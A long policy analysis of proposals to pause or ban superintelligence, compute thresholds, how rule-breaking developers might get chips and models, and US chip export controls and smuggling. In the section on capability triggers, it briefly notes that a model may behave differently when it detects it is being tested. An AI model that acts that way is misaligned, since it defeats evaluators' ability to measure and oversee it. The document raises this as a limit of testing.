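The most disputed part of the bill concerns "precursor" characteristics, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and Reason reports that it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

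Del Schlangen, who wrote the Reason article, objects that this would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. In their September press release, the sponsors said today's models can automate research and hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. The criminal penalties would also apply to people who broke the law recklessly, without intending to.

Schlangen seems right about the wording. A ban on possessing systems that automate research would force companies to delete models that their customers use every day, setting American AI back several years instead of holding it where it is. Supporters could reply that regulators need to stop AI at the point where it automates research, because little time may remain after that, but this would justify only a ban on building more such systems or on using them for research.

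Other critics accept a pause but oppose a permanent ban by one country. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long wanted an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) argues that the bill goes too far. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department and the State Department to pursue agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American pause would take effect without them.

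In November, Casar called for a narrower measure, posting "Ban RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI designs ever better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it, according to *Reason*.

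A ban on recursive self-improvement would at least target the process most likely to cut a delay short. But it would be hard to draft, because companies already use AI in their research and lawmakers would have to decide how much help is too much. It would also be hard to enforce, because it would govern how a company uses its own models internally. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, when Newsweek reported that Sanders had again urged the Senate to adopt a pause and a ban.

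### Agreements between states

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of these proposals. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the main run. Without that limit, developers could keep making existing large models more capable.

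A developer that wanted to train above the monitored threshold would first submit its code, data and compute estimate to the Coalition Technical Body, a new international organisation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site. The body could pause the run if it found the results alarming, and could make exceptions for specialised work such as medical AI.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to move them into a monitored facility. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of a single legal cluster could therefore evade monitoring fairly easily but would need years to break the ban. Linking many small clusters would be much faster, and the draft restricts research into training spread over several sites.

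The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips and into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The technical body could monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest. Work on narrow uses, such as diagnosis or industrial automation, would remain legal, and people could keep using today's models.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts by consensus. The treaty would bind only states that sign it. Members would not have to enforce it against outsiders, but they would have to assist reasonable enforcement measures or at least not obstruct them. These measures would start with sanctions, with military action as a last resort. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, and during that year it would have to cooperate while the others made sure it did not keep the means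 to build superintelligence. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason not to cooperate, but its notice would warn the others.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such a halt the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and the controls could create some paths to authoritarian rule.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI become more capable on a timetable. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would first locate the world's AI chips and move them to declared data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would train better models in these data centres under a capability limit that both governments would raise at the same time and rate. Other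 countries would follow the rules in return for access to the models, data centres in their territory and a share of the wealth.

In the mid-2030s, the two governments would stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities when it reached roughly the level of the greatest human geniuses. AI systems at that level, which would count as AGI, would stay in secure data centres and work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. Progress towards superintelligence would resume around 2040, once people were very confident in the results. The 2040 date is partly a storytelling device. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to the plan, says the world should wait until 2100 if it takes that long to be sure.

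The two schemes therefore delay different things. Scher and colleagues would stop AI before it could automate AI research, and so would probably prevent AGI for as long as their treaty lasted. Plan A would allow AGI in the mid-2030s and put off superintelligence by about ten years. Its designers do not want to wait much longer because deals between rivals tend to collapse and the computing power needed for dangerous AI keeps falling. They expect one side could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and estimate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become decisive.

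### Training size or capability as the trigger

Some of these rules apply when a training run reaches a certain size, and others when a model can do certain things. The table converts the size thresholds into training time, assuming that chips run at 40% of full speed. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

| Training compute | What it would trigger | Time on sixteen H100s | Time at the largest known data centre |
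|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring under the MIRI draft | 18 days | 17 seconds |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training under the MIRI draft | 6 months | 3 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training under the MIRI draft | 5 years | 28 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU duties; pause under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 50 years | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Testing under Hawley's bill | 500 years | 2 days |

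The main advantage of a size threshold is that a developer can tell before training starts whether the rule applies. Regulators can also look for evidence of large training runs without the developer's help, because such runs need a lot of chips and electricity.

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. GPT-4, from 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI. DeepSeek-R1 is much better at mathematics and coding than the original GPT-4 but took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover GPT-4 and miss DeepSeek-R1.

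A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year as software improves. If software efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run three years from now would produce a model as capable as a 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP run today. If it grows 10-fold a year, the equivalent is 10²⁷ FLOP. Restrictions on research would slow these gains. With research effort at a tenth of its old level and the square-root returns assumed earlier, efficiency in the 3-fold case would grow less than threefold over the whole three years, instead of 27-fold. Scher and colleagues also expect that governments would have to revise their thresholds, and under their draft the technical body could test new models to decide where to set them.

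Capability rules address the abilities people fear, and they can catch a dangerous model however little compute was used to train it. Their main weakness is that a model can't be tested until it exists, and by then someone may have stolen the weights or started using it to build a successor. Tests can also miss abilities, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, or because users later find better ways to get results from it.

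Such definitions can also cover too much, as the dispute over precursors shows. Even a narrow definition has this problem if the ability it covers is useful. The June executive order singles out models that are good at hacking for review, but it also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models, where appropriate, to defend themselves.

The choice of trigger matters even more for developers who break the rules. A secret project will not bring its model in for testing, so a capability rule does little to expose it. The project still needs chips, so a rule about chips or training size gives inspectors something physical to look for. Capability tests are more useful for deciding what law-abiding companies may do, and Plan A uses them this way. Its ceiling limits capability, but it applies inside data centres that both governments already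 watch.

### Public and political support

Public distrust of AI is growing in the United States and increasingly takes the form of anger at data centres, according to the Center for American Progress. But people who distrust AI may not support a particular law, and they may feel differently about a pause once they hear what it would cost or that China might not join.

Support for restricting AI comes from both the left and the right. According to Axios, Sanders and Steve Bannon both oppose the spread of data centres, and no other leading politician in the United States had proposed banning superintelligence altogether before Sanders did. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The findings in the Senate's data centre bill cite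 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei as willing to support a pause or slowdown if other countries joined in, which is easy to promise while no such agreement exists.

The Trump administration is the largest obstacle to a ban in the United States. Cappelletti thought the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. In the week Sanders and Casar introduced it, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders urged Trump to work on limits with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, also quoted in Roll Call, wants an enforceable deal with China but declined to endorse the bill and called for "a more measured approach".

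The people who drafted the international plans know that adoption is a long way off. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Axios, for *First look*, that it is good to recommend the right policy even if the audience probably won't listen. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI responds that support for a policy can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss, and proposes that the United States and China begin with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The June withdrawal shows how fast a government can act when a model alarms it. Ten days earlier, the same administration had disclaimed any power to license AI. But the withdrawal took one letter to one American company, whereas the MIRI draft needs Washington and Beijing to agree, build an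 inspectorate and move nearly all the world's AI chips under its supervision.

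## What a developer outside the rules would need

A developer who ignores the rules still needs chips, electricity, skilled people and research ideas, and would save a lot of time by starting from somebody else's model. A secret state project, an established company and a small group would each be short of different things.

### Chips, power and people

A government that wanted 100,000 H100 chips for a secret project would pay about $3 billion at 2025 prices, which any large state could afford. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts, less than half the 350 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis.

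Getting the chips would be harder than paying for them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), so the project would need around 0.6% of them. A state could buy them before the rules took effect, divert them from its own lawful data centres, smuggle them in, or make them if it had the factories. Running at 40% of full speed, the project's chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though it labels that estimate speculative.

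The supply of researchers might be the tighter limit. If only tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, as Scher estimates, most countries have very few of them. The United States and China could draw on their own citizens. Any other government would probably have to recruit secretly abroad, and the people it hired would lose touch with colleagues elsewhere.

On the day a halt began, an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would already have the staff, the unpublished methods and the weights. Scher expects that such companies could lawfully go on serving their existing models, so they would keep a lot of chips too. But they would have nowhere to do the forbidden work. Their researchers could move abroad, but their data centres couldn't, and the largest ones take about two years to build. A company that moved to a country with few chips would become a small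 group with unusually good people. If it moved to a country with plenty of chips, it would depend on that government's protection and would be hard to distinguish from a state programme.

A skilled team can make up for some missing hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, for a version of Llama 3.1 that performed about as well or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and even if it is right, an elevenfold reduction is small next to the hardware gap that a group of amateurs would face.

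That group might manage to get sixteen H100s, which need about as much power as three home car chargers. In a year, the chips would perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. The group would need about 21 years to match that training run and about 2,500 years to match Grok 4's.

Many small groups could pool their chips over the internet. Epoch AI thinks this is technically feasible at frontier scale, but the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used for frontier models, and Epoch does not expect them to catch up this decade. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also points out that spreading a run over many sites does not reduce the compute it takes.

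### How much research fits on eight chips

Inventing new training methods may not require a data centre, even though training a frontier model does. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. All concern pretraining, the main training run that comes before developers refine a model. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. Barnett also recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was, and counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under various compute caps.

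About half of the innovations could have been developed under a cap of eight H100s. A limit on total operations at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, would also have allowed about half. Scher gives that level as around 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in less than two days. The experiments for the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, and sixteen H100s could repeat them in under two hours. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations to develop. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so developers can check the answer without training a whole model, although testing can require many chips for a short time.

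Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the paper leaves out much of the compute that the research used. It counts published experiments, but not failed attempts, the earlier work that researchers built on, or the later tests that showed a method still worked in a large model. It also covers only open models, because nobody outside Google, OpenAI or Anthropic knows how much compute their secret methods took to develop. However, researchers with few chips would probably waste less compute.

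Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A cap of eight chips might block much more future research than the historical count suggests, unless researchers have been using more compute simply because they had it.

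A group with eight chips could collect many promising methods without knowing which would work at larger scale. A model's performance improves with training compute along a curve, and the curve is steeper for some methods than for others. The method that is ahead at 10¹⁹ FLOP may be well behind at 10²⁵, and small runs don't measure the steepness precisely enough to predict this. According to Scher, developers report that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. Gundlach and colleagues note that some algorithms might instead make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a group with eight chips would discard them.

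### Why a fixed cap weakens

Algorithmic progress erodes a fixed limit on compute, and a simple formula gives the time this takes. Suppose that AGI would take a training run of C FLOP today, that a group can manage R, and that the requirement falls by a factor of a each year. After t years the requirement is C/aᵗ. The group can meet it once this has fallen to R, which happens after

t = ln(C/R) / ln(a)

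years. A group with a thousandth of the necessary compute would get there in about 6.3 years if a is 3, and in about 17 years if a is 1.5.

The slower rate may be more accurate for a group that can only do small training runs. The 22,000-fold efficiency gain estimated for 2012 to 2023 works out to 2.83-fold a year, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold in small runs, or about 1.5-fold a year.

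Governments can also influence the rate, because such a group relies mostly on other people's discoveries. If a ban cut worldwide research effort to a tenth, and progress followed the square root of effort as in the earlier growth model, a 3-fold yearly gain would shrink to 1.4-fold and the 6.3 years would become 20.

Cheaper hardware helps the group. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year and the group can keep buying chips, a fixed yearly budget closes the thousandfold gap in 4.6 years instead of 6.3, or in 8.6 years instead of 17. Controls on chip sales and chip research might reduce this advantage, but a cap on training runs would not.

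C is unknown because nobody has built AGI. It could be ten times the compute of today's largest training runs, ten thousand times, or far less. The table shows how long two developers would wait under a range of guesses for C. One has sixteen H100s and the other has 100,000, and each final training run lasts a year.

| Compute that AGI would take today | Sixteen H100s, 3-fold yearly gains | Sixteen H100s, 1.5-fold yearly gains | 100,000 H100s, 3-fold yearly gains | 100,000 H100s, 1.5-fold yearly gains |
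|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 years | 9.6 years | No wait | No wait |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.7 years | 21 years | No wait | No wait |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 12 years | 32 years | 4 years | 11 years |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 16 years | 44 years | 8 years | 22 years |

These figures understate how long a violator would wait. "No wait" means only that the compute would be enough for somebody who already knew the right method, and none of the figures allows for experiments or failed runs. A project that spent nine tenths of its compute on those would wait between two and six years longer. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of C, it is less sensitive to C than one might expect: if a guess at C is wrong by a factor of 100, the date moves by about four years at the faster rate and eleven at the slower one. In the top row, however, the cap does not work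 for any developer, including those who comply with it.

### Open weights, theft and AI researchers

Any violator could start from the very capable models that companies have already published. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a proprietary model had reached the same score on a general index 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

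Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on task length, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports 6–7 months for hacking ability. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, included non-public tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, compared with two months by DeepSeek's own figures.

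Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement about the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. Overall, open models seem to be three to ten months behind the best released models.

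These lags were measured while the leaders kept improving their models, and some of the followers' progress may come from copying them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Following also appears to take much less compute than leading. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came about half a year after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with roughly a ninetieth of the estimated training compute. In a halt, law-abiding companies would stop publishing better weights and building better models to copy, so a violator would have a good starting point but would have to make any further progress alone.

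Governments could ban new open-weight releases, but they could not recall existing ones. Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warns that open models with growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Hardware still limits what people can do with downloaded weights. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. But one copy running on one card is only modestly useful to an AI project. Kryś and colleagues point out that running open models at scale takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters, and costs more than most people can afford.

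Theft would remove the lag altogether, and a thief could take models that a company never released. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a terabyte or two, which fits on a portable drive. States with good intelligence services are the most likely thieves. A small group would need an insider or luck. If a thief put the weights online, the effect would be the same as an open release.

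Stealing a model does not give the thief the methods and data that produced it, or any chips. The model's value to a secret AGI project would depend mostly on whether it could do AI research. If it could, it would relieve the shortage of people, which is probably the hardest shortage for most states to fix by other means. Scher notes that AI systems that do research are also harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

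AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips for experiments, so a project short of compute would get less out of them. Training compute may also limit how far better algorithms can raise capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which capability can't exceed T², where T is training compute in suitable units, however clever the researchers are. A project with a hundredth of its rivals' training compute would then have a limit one ten-thousandth as high on that scale. Real AI may not behave like this, but if it does, a small project could get stuck even with a huge supply of research talent.

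### If a new method needs little compute

The most serious challenge to compute limits comes from people who think AGI will need little compute. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, doubts that language models will ever become AGI. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does, and guesses that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train it from scratch to human level. This would be a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s could perform a thousandth of that in less than six weeks.

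Byrnes' main evidence is the human brain. The cortex is made of about 100 million repeating units of fairly uniform design, and the instructions for building it fit in a small genome. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors had needed on the savannah. So a very powerful learning algorithm exists, though nobody yet knows how it works.

Byrnes thinks that if somebody found it, getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take perhaps 0–30 person-years of work. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train one. Knowing the location and the code of every large data centre would help inspectors only slightly. In the formula, C would already be below R, even for a hobbyist.

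The brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but people may not work out the method soon, and it may not run on a gaming chip. Byrnes says that researchers have tried for decades, with billions of dollars, and estimates, with little confidence, that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away. Language models have improved enormously since Byrnes wrote, which weakens the claim that they are a dead end but not the claim that a more efficient method exists.

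Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. Byrnes's exceptions are wheeled suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction, and only the last looks much like AGI. Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that nobody had then proved despite a $1 million prize. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. An idea can evidently go undiscovered for more than 160 years and then be found with AI's help, so the rarity of past breakthroughs is a weaker guide to future ones than it used to be.

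The transformer's inventors tested it on eight chips, so a small group could have discovered it. But most of its value came later, to companies that could train much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made frontier developers tens of thousands of times more efficient, while for small developers algorithms improved about as fast as hardware did. No small group has led the field, and even the best open-weight models come from companies with large clusters.

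That record comes from years when compute was growing, and Barnett too thinks a strict cap could push researchers towards methods that need less of it. A rule that limited only compute might therefore encourage the research that would most undermine it.

Politics could make this worse. Byrnes says campaigns against AI focus so heavily on language models that researchers who want to replace those models can present their own work as the safe alternative. Byrnes calls regulating people who play with toy models and publish the results "a hell of an ask", and considers it too unlikely to be worth discussing. Scher and colleagues nevertheless propose such regulation in their draft agreement.

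### Which developers regulation can stop

Limits on compute would nearly prevent a small group from building AGI, as long as AGI requires something like a frontier training run. If it requires 10²⁷ FLOP, a group with sixteen chips would need 8–21 years, even if other people keep supplying it with better methods. If somebody finds a method that runs on a gaming chip, chip limits would barely affect the group. Only restrictions on research and publication would help against that, by making it less likely that anyone finds the method or shares it.

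Regulation can stop an established company more reliably than any other kind of developer, provided the company's government is willing to enforce the law. The company might get away with small experiments in a lawful data centre, and by Barnett's count these could be productive, but it could not easily train a frontier model there. If it moved abroad, the rules would probably delay it by the years it needed to assemble new hardware. After that, its progress would depend on the host country.

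The case against regulation is strongest when the developer is a state programme. If AGI required 10²⁷ FLOP, limits on compute would hardly slow a state with 100,000 chips, which would mainly have to find people and methods. If AGI required 10²⁹ FLOP, the same limits would delay the state by 4–11 years, and longer if a research ban had cut off the supply of new ideas. If the state could get only 10,000 chips, it would have to wait another two to six years, so controls on the chip trade could delay it even if some chips got through.

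## What chip export controls show about enforcement

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese government opposes the controls, and Chinese companies badly want the chips. No other restriction on an AI input has faced such a capable opponent, so the controls are the best evidence of how well chip limits work against a state that does not accept them.

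### The rules and their reversals

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. The 2022 rules required a licence to export chips above a set performance level to China, so Nvidia designed chips that stayed below it. BIS restricted those too in October 2023. It also began to require licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world (STR Trade, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and to more chipmaking equipment (BIS 2024).

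The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the rules. It stopped sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for more powerful chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to consider applications case by case (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Even so, Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

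In November 2026, the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's own units, which works out at about 760 H100s. At 40% of full speed, that many chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, more than twice what it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

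The November rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A policy fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen that before.

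BIS has been slow to close loopholes. Nvidia could sell its first slower chips to China for about a year, and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad for four years. After the administration dropped a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing in May 2025, it was unclear whether Chinese subsidiaries outside China still needed licences. A year later, BIS confirmed that they did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

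### How many chips got through

In 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected that smugglers could get thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year if they tried. The researchers wanted to keep the number to tens or hundreds (CNAS, 2023).

Smuggling soon exceeded that forecast. Gregory Allen, citing industry sources, told a House committee that large-scale operations were under way by early 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of China's capacity for training AI.

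CNAS got this estimate by repeatedly simulating two smuggling routes: shell companies buying small batches from resellers, and cloud companies acting as fronts to buy large batches from manufacturers. It based the order sizes and the number of fronts on press reports where it could. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. It describes the listings data as patchy and probably unreliable.

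Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute, and roughly as much as xAI had at the time. It is also more than six times the size of the 100,000-chip secret project considered earlier, although the smuggled chips went to many buyers.

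Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. The export-side estimate added up public allegations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. The China-side estimate multiplied the number of sellers by the amount each one sold. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the China-side estimate reuses much of CNAS's earlier work. The export-side estimate depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

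Two alleged schemes account for nearly 90% of the volume in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Both involved a Southeast Asian company that could lawfully buy tens of thousands of chips. If this is typical, inspectors could concentrate on a few large companies, which matter much more than the many small sellers. However, large schemes may dominate the list only because reporters and prosecutors are more likely to notice them.

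### Prosecutions and inspections

The largest criminal case began in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of these allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection.

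One defendant, the broker Willy Sun, has pleaded guilty, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant is still at large. Super Micro and Nvidia are not defendants.

EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases. The other cases are much smaller. One involved 400 older A100 chips and another about 1,600 H100s, by Epoch AI's count. Singapore has also arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, and prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 high-end servers had reached China.

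In the autumn, federal authorities also arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. On December 8, prosecutors unsealed an indictment that accuses a Chinese electronics executive of diverting chips for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, as Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Five days before the indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

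These cases show that investigators can uncover large schemes, but not quickly. The $510 million worth of servers would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. The servers could have performed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the ten months between those shipments and the indictment, more than half the estimated compute for Grok 4. The indictment did not lead to their recovery, because American police cannot seize equipment in China.

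### Budgets, trackers and location checks

BIS had a budget of $191 million when CNAS published its estimate in 2025, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. The servers in the Super Micro case cost 13 times the agency's budget. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice what BIS spent on enforcement in a year.

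Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought were likely to be diverted to China. Trackers can show where a shipment goes and provide evidence for a prosecution, but investigators have to suspect the shipment before it leaves.

Location checks built into the chips could cover every buyer. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That is enough to show that a chip is near Singapore and not in Shanghai. If a chip stops replying, the check cannot show where it has gone, but inspectors know which buyer to visit.

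The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to verify whether anyone has diverted their advanced chips, such as location signals or periodic inspections. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

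In March 2026, a House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act that gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that this is too slow and that inspections should be random or at very short notice, so that owners have no time to prepare. The Super Micro case supports the second point, since the defendants allegedly prepared for inspections.

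Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on December 3. Negotiators included the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill released on December 8, which both chambers still had to vote on, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Act would apply to future exports and transfers, so it would do little about the chips already in China.

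### The effect on Chinese AI

The controls have helped keep China well behind in compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. American chips are also faster on average, so the gap in computing power would be more than threefold. More than half of the Chinese total was chips Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules.

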